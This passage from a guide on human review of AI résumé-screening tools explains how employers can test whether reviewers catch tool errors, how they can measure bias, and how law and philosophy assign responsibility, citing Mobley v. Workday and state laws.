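- the evidence she had, including what the applicant sent
- what she knew about the tool's purpose, inputs and limitations
- whether she approved, changed or overrode the result, and why

The August proposal required all of these. It also required a reply telling the applicant the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and the specific reasons. The reviewer should add a note about the abbreviation the model misread, then search for other applicants the model marked as unlicensed. If there are 30, she can check their résumés in about half an hour, and any licensed electricians she finds will benefit from the complaint without having made one.

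Letting the firm refuse a review because it has already filled the post would reward employers for filling jobs before anyone could object, and the firm would never learn about the abbreviation. The August proposal offered some support for refusing such a review as pointless, because it defined a meaningful review as one that could change the adverse outcome. It didn't specify what an employer owes someone who was wrongly rejected when the job is gone.

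Dismissing the new electrician would only wrong somebody else. The firm can tell the applicant in writing that it rejected her by mistake, correct her record, and invite her to interview for its next similar vacancy without using the tool to screen her again. That invitation is worth very little if the firm hires electricians only every five years, but a good deal if it hires them every month. The firm would do better to avoid the situation by sending notices on the day of the decision, giving people a week to reply, and reviewing the replies the following week, before making any offers.

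## Measuring whether the review works

In the invented case of the electrician, the firm learnt only from her complaint that its tool had misread a licence. Most people who lose out don't complain, so employers, auditors and regulators need another way to find out whether reviewers catch the tool's errors.

Employers' own accounts are not enough to show whether the review works. In the survey of organisations using AI that the ICO cites, 67% reported significant checking of the output, but a firm can report this without ever having caught an error.

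Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the auditor can have reviewers work with the tool for a set time and count how many of its errors they detect and correct. The checklist is easy to apply, but a firm could pass it with reviewers who catch no errors. Testing takes time and people who know how to run a study, and the result for one job may not hold for another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. Before doing either, an employer can look at the records its software already keeps.

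### What the logs can show

A review system can log which files a reviewer opened, how long she spent on each, whether she changed the outcome and what reason she gave. These records are more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming that a review was good.

A reviewer who confirmed 600 rejections but opened only 40 files probably didn't consider the other 560 people. Even if she had opened all 600, she might not have read any of them. The employer should also find out what the software counts as opening a file, since reading in a preview pane or on paper may leave no record.

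A reviewer's average time per file can hide how little time she spent on most of them. An average of four minutes over 100 files could mean ten seconds on each of 90 and 38½ minutes on each of the other ten. It is more useful to count the files she closed faster than anyone could have read them. Long times prove little, because a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave a file open while she does something else.

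Auditors often look at how rarely reviewers disagree with the tool. The EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but asks whether the officers were using their own judgement. Auditors can't tell from the 95% figure, because someone reviewing an excellent tool should seldom disagree with it, and someone who wants to look independent can reverse a few harmless cases every week.

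Breaking overrides down by score helps a little. With a pass mark of 0.40, a reviewer might override 15% of the rejections that scored between 0.35 and 0.40 and none that scored below 0.20. She may be sensibly concentrating on close calls, or she may assume that a very low score must be right and so miss an applicant whose certificate the tool failed to read. Comparing reviewers' override rates is fair only if the system assigns files at random, since a recruiter who gets the most unusual vacancies has good reason to disagree with the tool more often.

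The same recorded reason in 200 files is still a warning, but varied phrasing no longer proves much, because a language model can write a different plausible reason for every file in seconds. One simple test is to remove the names from ten recorded reasons and ask a colleague to match them to the ten files. She should get most of them right if the reasons rest on facts in the files, whereas reasons that would fit anybody will give her about one correct match by luck.

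All of these numbers become weaker evidence once the employer rewards people for them. A bonus for long reading times, for example, will lead reviewers to record longer times even if they don't read more carefully. The logs are a good place to start looking for a problem, but the employer can't tell whether reviewers are right without knowing which of the tool's recommendations were wrong.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

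In an invented example, a tool makes 600 recommendations about whom to interview, and 60 are wrong. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each check all 600 and override 30. Ana corrects 24 errors and reverses 6 correct recommendations, while Ben corrects 3 and reverses 27.

| | Ana | Ben | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Errors corrected | 24 | 3 | 0 |
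| Sound recommendations spoiled | 6 | 27 | 0 |
| Errors left | 42 | 84 | 60 |

Ana and Ben both have a 5% override rate in the log, but Ana removes nearly a third of the errors, while Ben increases the total by 24.

Overall accuracy separates Ana from Ben, but not very clearly. Ana's final decisions are right 93% of the time and Ben's 86%, while someone who approved everything without looking would be right 90% of the time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy does not separate how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how cautious she is about acting.

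Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee software, where the signal is an error by the tool. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports one, given what she has noticed.

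The calculation starts with the hit rate, which is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of its sound recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Ana's hit rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%, and her false-alarm rate is 6 out of 540, or 1.1%. Ben's are 3 out of 60 and 27 out of 540, so both are 5%. He overrides sound recommendations at the same rate as wrong ones, which is the result he could expect from overriding 30 files at random.

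The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two rates. The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with a stronger or weaker impression that the tool has got it wrong. The impressions left by sound recommendations form one bell curve, and those left by errors form another of the same width, further along. She overrides whenever the impression passes her personal threshold. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and a spreadsheet can work it out:

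d′ = NORM.S.INV(hit rate) − NORM.S.INV(false-alarm rate)

For Ana, this gives −0.25 − (−2.29), or about 2.0. For Ben, it gives −1.64 − (−1.64), or 0. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the tool's errors from its sound recommendations at all. The formula fails if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, and the result is imprecise when there are only a few errors to catch.

The index is useful because it stays the same if a reviewer only becomes more willing to override. Suppose the employer encourages Ana to override whenever she has a reasonable doubt, and her hit rate rises to 70%. With the same d′, her false-alarm rate rises to about 6.6%, so she now corrects 42 errors and wrongly overrides about 36 sound recommendations. Total errors remaining rise from 42 to 54. But if all her overrides turn rejections into interviews, the employer interviews 18 more people who would have been wrongly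 rejected, along with 30 more who didn't need an interview, and it may well prefer that. Training and better information can raise d′, but her manager should decide openly how readily she should override, because that depends on which mistakes matter more.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish two standards of effectiveness: detecting errors and the more demanding standard of synergy, which at its best means that the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. Ana does better than the tool, but nobody knows how she would have done without it. To find out, the employer would need her to judge comparable files with and without the tool. Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which the same 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans with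 and without AI assistance. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias.

In practice, the employer doesn't know which 60 recommendations are wrong. It can still test the review by planting known errors or by having someone else judge the same files.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a mistake the employer puts in the queue on purpose, like the fictional threats in X-ray screening, to see whether the reviewer catches it. With a résumé-screening tool, it could be a low score on an invented application that clearly deserves an interview.

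Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. A reviewer who misses 5% of seeded errors still has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 in a test (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). A score of 60 out of 60 therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a miss rate of up to about 5%. Dividing three by the number of errors caught gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The estimate is poor for very small tests. After 10 out of 10 it gives 30%, but the exact limit is about 26%. To be confident of a miss rate below 1%, an employer would have to plant about 300 errors and see its reviewer catch every one.

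Seeded errors measure only the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who overrides everything will catch all 60 of them, so the test also needs invented applications that the tool has scored correctly, or some other check on her false alarms.

Every reviewer will do well on a test with absurd errors, such as a score of 3 for someone who already does the job elsewhere. The best errors to use are ones that the tool has actually made and somebody later caught, such as failing to recognise "JW lic." as a journeyman's licence. The employer can build new applications around the same fault. It should also keep planted errors rare, since a reviewer who finds one in every third file will become more suspicious than usual. The employer should tell her that it runs such tests, but not when.

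Real applicants are competing for the same interviews and the same reviewer's attention, so the test can harm them unless the employer takes some care:

- It should never change the score on a real person's application, because if the reviewer misses the change, that person loses the interview.
- It should remove invented applicants before it fills the interview places. Otherwise, one of them could take the 60th place from a real person.
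- It should add time for the test. Sixty more files at four minutes each take four hours, and without extra time the reviewer will hurry through the real ones.
- It should leave invented applicants out of its statistics and out of any data used to train the tool.

Seeded errors suit reviews that rely only on documents. They work poorly for dismissals, because a good reviewer would call the worker, and an invented worker can't answer. An employer could instead use old cases, such as a flagged absence that turned out to be approved leave, and ask the reviewer what she would check. This tests whether she knows how to investigate, but not whether she does so under pressure.

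### A second reviewer who can't see the first answer

In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of real cases without seeing the tool's recommendation, the score or the first reviewer's decision. A third person settles any disagreement. This is a version of the parallel check that the EDPS describes, but here the employer checks only a sample, to measure the review rather than to correct every case.

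The sample has to include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the tool, because those cases contain the errors she missed. For Ana, the second reviewer could re-read all 30 overrides and one in three of the 570 recommendations Ana accepted, which is 190. If the second reviewer confirms 24 of the overrides and finds 12 errors among the 190, the employer can estimate that Ana missed about 36 errors in all and caught 24 of about 60, a hit rate of 40%. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be between about 30% and 50%. Even so, the employer could easily tell Ana from Ben, for whom the same check would typically give a hit rate close to 5%. Re-reading 220 files takes the second reviewer nearly 15 hours for each reviewer checked.

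The share of cases on which two reviewers agree is a poor measure of whether the review works. If two people each depart from the tool in 5% of cases at random, they will still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two agree on 95% of cases, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

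Two reviewers can genuinely agree and still be wrong. If two recruiters both distrust employment gaps, each will confirm the other's rejection of an applicant with a two-year gap, and the check will record no error. A second reviewer from outside the team helps, particularly someone who does the job in question.

### What happened to the people the employer turned away

Every method described so far compares one person's judgement with another's. An employer wants to know how well the applicants would have done the work, but it finds that out only for those it hires. Researchers who train hiring models have the same gap in their data.

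The missing outcomes also distort an employer's view of its reviewers. If the employer judges Ana's overrides by the resulting hires, it will see the bad hires she advanced but never the good candidates she turned away, and she will learn to confirm the tool's rejections.

The employer can fill part of the gap by randomly advancing a few people whom the tool would reject. Suppose 400 applicants fall below the pass mark. The employer draws 30 of them by lot and interviews them along with everyone else, without telling the interviewers which candidates they are or what they scored. If the interviewers find six of the 30 suitable, the best estimate is that 20% of the rejected group, or 80 people, were suitable. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 155, though even 30 would be worth knowing about.

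The comparison with people above the mark matters more than the percentage of people below it who are found suitable. If the interviewers find 22% of applicants just above the mark suitable and 20% of those just below it, the pass mark is separating people who are about equally suitable. An employer that cares mainly about this comparison can draw its sample of 30 from scores just under the mark, though it will then learn nothing about people with very low scores.

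At an hour per interview, the experiment takes 30 hours. The employer should add these interviews to its usual number, because otherwise 30 other applicants would lose theirs. It should also leave out people who lack an essential requirement, such as a licence for a driving job, since it would learn nothing from interviewing them.

An interview still gives only the interviewer's opinion of a candidate. To learn about performance, the employer would have to hire some of the six and follow them for months, and six people are too few to support any conclusion about the other 394. A firm that fills the same job every month could combine the results over a year or two, but a firm that hires one accountant every three years has to rely on seeded errors and second reviews.

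### Selection rates before and after review

A reviewer can correct many errors and still treat one group worse than another. Suppose the 60 errors Ana reviewed were all wrong rejections, 30 of men and 30 of women, and her 24 corrections helped 20 men and four women. Her overall d′ would still be about 2.0.

Comparing hit rates for each group would reveal this, but that requires knowing which rejections were wrong. Calculating selection rates requires knowing only how many people in each group applied and advanced. In an invented hiring round, 400 men and 300 women apply for 180 interview places.

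| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends | 108 of 400 (27%) | 72 of 300 (24%) | 0.89 |
| After review | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.67 |

The tool's recommendations are nearly balanced, but the reviewers then move 12 places from women to men, which creates most of the final gap. An employer that measured only the final result would probably blame the software.

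American employers check such ratios against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule treats one group's selection rate as substantially lower than another's if it is less than 80% of the other rate, so a ratio of 0.67 fails and 0.89 passes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has warned that passing may not be enough to show that a procedure is lawful. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, courts often use statistical significance instead, which measures how likely a gap that large would be by chance alone.

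Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap among the 700 applicants. If men and women had the same prospects, a gap of ten percentage points or more would arise about three times in 1,000. With 12 of 40 men and six of 30 women, the percentages and the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap more than one time in three.

A real gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination either. The men who applied for this job may have been better qualified on average. Paretti (2025) explains in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* how a disparate impact claim works under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The claimant first has to show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer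 refused to adopt an equally effective alternative without that effect. The 0.67 is evidence for the first step, and the comparison before and after review helps identify the practice.

A good ratio also doesn't show that the process is fair. It could hide a problem for a smaller group, such as women over 50, or for disabled applicants whom the employer didn't count. The two groups could also have equal selection rates while reviewers correct far more wrong rejections in one than in the other. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone measuring whether reviewers detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness, and no single process can meet all the competing definitions.

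The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official backing. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), these probably include the guidance on identifying unequal effects. The text was not yet public, and the existing guidelines generally remain in place until the new rule takes effect. The EEOC planned to finish the rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

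Withdrawing the guidelines would not change Title VII. The EEOC has largely stopped pursuing complaints based only on unequal effects, but private claimants and state agencies can still pursue them. An employer therefore has reason to keep calculating the ratio, and 0.80 remains a reasonable point to start investigating. A separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep data on applicants' race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that then stopped collecting these data could no longer tell whether its tool or its reviewers had produced a gap.

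### When to retrain, move the pass mark or stop the tool

An employer should decide how it will respond to each result before it sees the numbers, because a hit rate of 40% will look more acceptable once somebody has to pay to improve it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can justify in hindsight whatever it did as the best possible option. There is no official target, so the employer has to set its own minimum, which should be stricter for dismissals than for a first sift of résumés.

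Low hit rates have several causes, and retraining fixes only some of them. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the reviewer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. Their hiring example is a tool that transcribes recorded interviews and gives each applicant a fit score. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, particularly for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees only the score can't catch the errors, however much training she gets. In the example, the manager also has software that monitors sound quality and transcription errors. If she ignores that information on her screen, training or a shorter queue might help.

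| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| one reviewer misses errors that colleagues catch in the same test | check her workload, retrain her and have someone re-read her recent cases |
| all the reviewers miss the same kind of error | change what they can see, then test them again |
| reviewers spoil more recommendations than they correct | tell them what the tool does well, and narrow the grounds for overriding it |
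| applicants just below the pass mark do as well as those just above it | lower the pass mark, or have a person read everyone in that range |
| high scorers do no better than low scorers | stop using the tool |
| a gap between groups appears in the tool's recommendations | examine the label, the features and the pass mark |
| a gap appears only after review | examine the overrides and the instructions to reviewers |

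If d′ stays near 0 even after reviewers have had good information, training and enough time, the employer should stop presenting the review as a safeguard. It can take the decision away from the tool or, where the law allows, treat the outcomes as solely automated and provide the corresponding protections.

Pausing a tool should require less evidence than abandoning it. Six wrong rejections among the first 30 files in a sample justify holding the remaining emails for two days while the reviewer reads more. Scrapping the tool after 30 files would be rash, because the next 30 might contain only one error.

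Somebody also has to be able to act on the results. In the example from Gaube and colleagues, the hiring manager can disregard one applicant's score, and the compliance officers and a technician who watches the overall figures can stop the tool. Writing down these roles revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other, so every row of the table needs to name one person.

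A good test result also goes out of date. Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat the tests, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. A provider that replaces the language model in its product may remove the errors that reviewers have learnt to spot and introduce others. The employer can run its old test applications through the new model overnight to see which ones the model gets wrong. It will need to write new applications to test the reviewers, who may remember the old ones.

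## Assigning responsibility when a decision is wrong

An employer that re-reads its rejections will eventually find someone it should have interviewed, and people will ask whose fault it was. Suppose the tool scored an applicant with a two-year gap in his work history at 0.29, against a pass mark of 0.40, and a reviewer with 30 seconds for each file confirmed the rejection. His covering letter explained that he had been ill and had recovered, and he was better qualified than several people the firm interviewed.

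| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | the model marks people down for gaps | the label, the weight on gaps, the warnings in the manual |
| Employer | how many applications to expect and how many hours of review it was paying for | whether to use the tool, the time per file, when the emails go out |
| Manager who set the pass mark | how many people the team could interview, but not that 0.40 ruled out a gap of about four months | the pass mark |
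| Reviewer | the score and the latest job title, but not the letter | this one outcome |

Any of the four could have prevented the rejection. He would have passed if gaps had carried no weight or if the pass mark had been lower, and probably if the reviewer had had time to read his letter. All four helped cause the result, but so did the recruiters whose old decisions trained the model, and nobody would think of disciplining them.

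A person is to blame for a result only if they caused it, knew or should have known what was likely to happen, and had a reasonable chance to act differently. On these facts the reviewer is hard to blame, though she would be to blame if she had spent her four minutes per file on her email. The manager is at fault if the manual warned that gaps lower the score and he never opened it. If the provider did not disclose this, much of the blame moves to the provider.

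Legal liability is a duty to pay or put things right, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing blameworthy. An employer is generally liable for discrimination by its staff at work even if its directors knew nothing about it. An employer can also be blameworthy without being liable. If the applicant had spent the two years travelling, the firm might have been just as careless with his file, but discrimination law would probably give him no claim.

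Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. It can fall on a director who neither caused the mistake nor deserves blame for it. She may have to find out what happened before anyone can decide who caused the mistake and who deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. He starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, meaning they knew enough about what would happen and could have acted otherwise. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control because the machine follows its design. A learning machine gets its rules from data and may go on changing them in use, so its maker and operator can't, in principle, predict everything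 it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

The claim about prediction doesn't apply well to most hiring tools, because their weights usually stay fixed until the provider retrains them. Nobody could have predicted that the tool would reject this particular applicant, but anyone with access to it could have tested it and found the rule that excluded him. People who didn't know about the rule because they never tested for it still had control. Deborah Johnson argues more broadly in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the practices people adopt for designing and using a technology. A firm that knowingly uses an unpredictable tool has chosen to take a risk with other people's jobs.

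The rejection looks more like what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The provider had some of the knowledge needed to prevent the mistake, and the manager had the rest. An employer can fix this by making one person responsible for collecting that knowledge.

Matthias's argument has more force for language models. In tests by Roy and colleagues, one model scored the same résumé very differently under two surnames. An employer could test carefully for differences between surname groups, find none, and still lose a good applicant to such a fluke. Perhaps nobody would be to blame. But Matthias extends his conclusion to legal liability, where it is much less convincing, because employers have long been legally liable for the conduct of staff whom they couldn't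 fully predict either.

### Control without a person in every decision

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to describe what would keep people responsible for machines that act by themselves. Their main examples are weapons and self-driving cars. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
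- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The hypothetical tool fails the first condition. A decent employer wouldn't want a past illness to count against anyone, but the tool would have produced a score of 0.29 whatever the letter said. It probably fails the second condition too, because the engineer at the provider who understood the weights knew little about the job, and the manager, who did know the job, didn't understand what his pass mark did.

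On this account, a tool that its users understood well, and that responded to the right reasons, could be under meaningful human control even if nobody looked at any of the individual cases. Its decisions would still lack meaningful human involvement in the ICO's sense.

One objection to tracking is that people have different reasons. The finance director may mainly want to fill the post cheaply, and the tool may track that reason perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that only moral reasons count, but people will then disagree about which reasons those are. Tracing has a more practical weakness. A firm could train someone to understand the tool thoroughly but give her no power to change it. The decision could easily be traced to her, but it would be unfair to blame her for it.

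### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish argues that automation spreads control over many people and machines, but people still tend to blame one person close to the accident. She uses the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left the pilots out of practice and then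 returned control to them in an emergency.

The reviewer who has 30 seconds per file fits this description well. Her name is in the log, and the firm can truthfully tell the applicant that a trained employee confirmed the decision.

Some operators do have control and use it badly, and sympathy for operators can wrongly excuse them. Elish's case studies show how blame can go to the wrong person, but not how often it does. To help distinguish operators who are at fault from those who are wrongly blamed, accident investigators use a substitution test. They ask whether another competent person, with the same screen and the same time, would have made the same mistake. If so, retraining this reviewer will achieve little. An employer should be suspicious of its own investigations if they all end with a reviewer being retrained.

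### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green doubts that rules requiring human oversight do much good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, which assume that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and override it at the right moments. Green argues from research on human judgement that people mostly can't do this, and the experiments with recruiters give his argument considerable support.

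Green thinks an ineffective safeguard does harm in two ways. Officials can win acceptance for a faulty or controversial tool by promising that a person will check it. When the tool then makes a mistake, the promise shifts the blame from the agency and the provider to the employee who was supposed to catch it.

He would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

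Private employers could easily adopt the first stage. A firm could run the tool on closed vacancies, check whether high scorers performed better than low scorers, and test its reviewers with planted errors before any applicant depended on them. The second stage has no close equivalent because company managers aren't elected, although German works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. Colorado, by contrast, dropped yearly impact assessments but kept human review on request.

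The best reply to Green is that tests before use measure a tool's average performance. A tool could pass every such test and still misjudge an applicant whose letter explains a gap in employment, and only a person who reads the letter can correct that mistake. The hiring studies partly support this, because reviewers contributed most when they had information the tool lacked. Green could answer that reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each file will almost never notice the unusual case, so their review provides almost no protection.

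Human review can protect some people from wrong decisions, which is a good reason to pay for it, but it doesn't make a bad tool fit to use. An employer that would be embarrassed to use the tool without a reviewer should ask exactly which errors it expects her to catch, and whether there is evidence that she catches them.

### The claim against Workday

Courts have to assign liability even when philosophers disagree about blame. The most closely watched American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, before Judge Rita Lin in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). One rejection arrived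 at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. He recalls in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* that this made him suspect a bot. The timing is weak evidence, because software can also send a person's decision overnight.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. He must still show that federal discrimination law covers Workday, even though he wasn't applying to work there. Judge Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, but in July 2024 she let him argue that it acted as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Akin, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. She put much weight on how far the software made decisions by itself. At that stage a judge asks only whether the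 claim could succeed if the allegations are true, so Mobley still has to prove the delegation.

The theory gives providers a reason to want their customers to oversee the tools. If recruiters really make the decisions, the employer has delegated little, and the provider has a better defence. Workday's spokesperson took this line in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, denying that the tools make hiring decisions and saying that customers keep full control. Workday also says that its software assesses only qualifications and that the company tests its products for bias.

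On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that, under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, so Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on first finding a customer liable. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that the tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. This is close to what happened to the applicant with the two-year gap, but the judge ruled only that Hughes could add the allegation.

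### Whether 15,000 people can sue together

American age-discrimination law lets a court provisionally approve a group, called a collective, so that people who may have the same claim can hear about the case and choose to join. Judge Lin approved one on 16 May 2025 for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for approval is low at that stage. Mobley met it by alleging that all the applicants were subject to a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system. An order of 7 October 2026 confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

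The claims about race, sex and disability need a different procedure, a class action, which would cover everyone who fits the class definition except those who opt out where the law allows it. The plaintiffs asked for one in September. According to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026), they argued that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone.

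Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group too. It mainly argues that the applicants have too little in common, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to contact. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that the features assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. It also argues that because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

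Workday points out that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't, with rejection or silence from both groups. This shows that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether a tool scored them. It is poor evidence that the tools did no harm, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The useful comparison would be between the two groups' success rates.

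Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing age claims, Workday wants the court to dismiss the claims of those who joined but leave them free to sue individually, though few people would spend years in court over one job application.

No court has yet decided whether the features scored these applicants or disadvantaged any group, whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent, or whether the features are justified as job-related. Judge Lin's earlier ruling that job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law could also be overturned, as federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite. In July she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so it may come up again after a final judgment.

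### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado's SB 26-189 holds the provider and the employer each liable only in proportion to its own fault when someone brings a claim under the state's existing discrimination law. The main limit is that the provider isn't liable if the violation came from using the tool "in a manner that was not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" (quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*).

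Providers therefore have a reason to write cautious manuals. A provider could print "a person must read every application" on the first page and still sell the tool to firms it knows won't have the time. The words "marketed" and "advertised" should make this harder. On the natural reading, a provider whose sales staff promised automatic rejections can't call them an unintended use, whatever the manual says. The provider must also give the employer a statement of the tool's intended uses, known risks and limitations, and the kinds of data used to train it, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). An employer that ignored a clear warning in that statement would find it hard to blame the provider.

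Suppose the applicant's illness counts as a disability, he wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the provider and 30% to the employer. The provider owes him $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The act doesn't make either liable for the other's share beyond what existing law allows, so if the provider is bankrupt, the applicant may get only $30,000.

Contracts often contain an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses. A large provider could use one to make a small employer pay the whole $100,000. Colorado voids such clauses if they shift a company's liability for its own discrimination. Argento, Gordon and Wang, in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, note an exception for a provider that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way.

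Dividing liability by fault makes legal responsibility follow blame more closely, which seems fairer to the two companies. But it makes things harder for the applicant, who knows least about what each company did.

### When a person approved the output

A real human role in a decision can release an employer from some duties under the rules on automated decisions, but not from discrimination law. From 1 January 2026, an employer breaks the amended Illinois Human Rights Act if its use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge has a discriminatory effect. The definition of AI in Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) covers systems that generate recommendations as well as decisions. An employer can't escape liability by showing that a recruiter accepted the recommendation. Reed Smith notes that the Illinois act also forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for a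 protected characteristic.

California reached a similar result through Civil Rights Council regulations, in force since October 2025, which are separate from the state's privacy regulations and SB 947. They prohibit automated systems that discriminate against applicants or employees, individually or as a class. They cover systems that facilitate a human decision, including tools that only rank résumés for a recruiter. They also treat anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, even when software does the screening.

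A balanced final result may not protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones from those who passed. The US Supreme Court held that the final figures were no defence against claims by people the test had excluded. By the same reasoning, if a screening stage wrongly removes applicants, reviewers don't correct that by restoring the balance among the last 60.

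Employers do not help their case by saying that the provider built the tool. Under New Jersey's regulations, they may be liable even when they rely on another company's software and do not intend to discriminate. Under Connecticut's 2026 law, using a tool is expressly not a defence to a discrimination complaint.

In California and Connecticut, evidence of testing for bias can count in the employer's favour. Human review also helps if it prevents an unlawful rejection.

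### Records that make a decision answerable

Two years after a rejection, the manager may have left and the provider may have replaced the model, so anyone who has to explain the decision will depend on the records the employer kept.

| Record | What it would show about the two-year gap |
|---|---|
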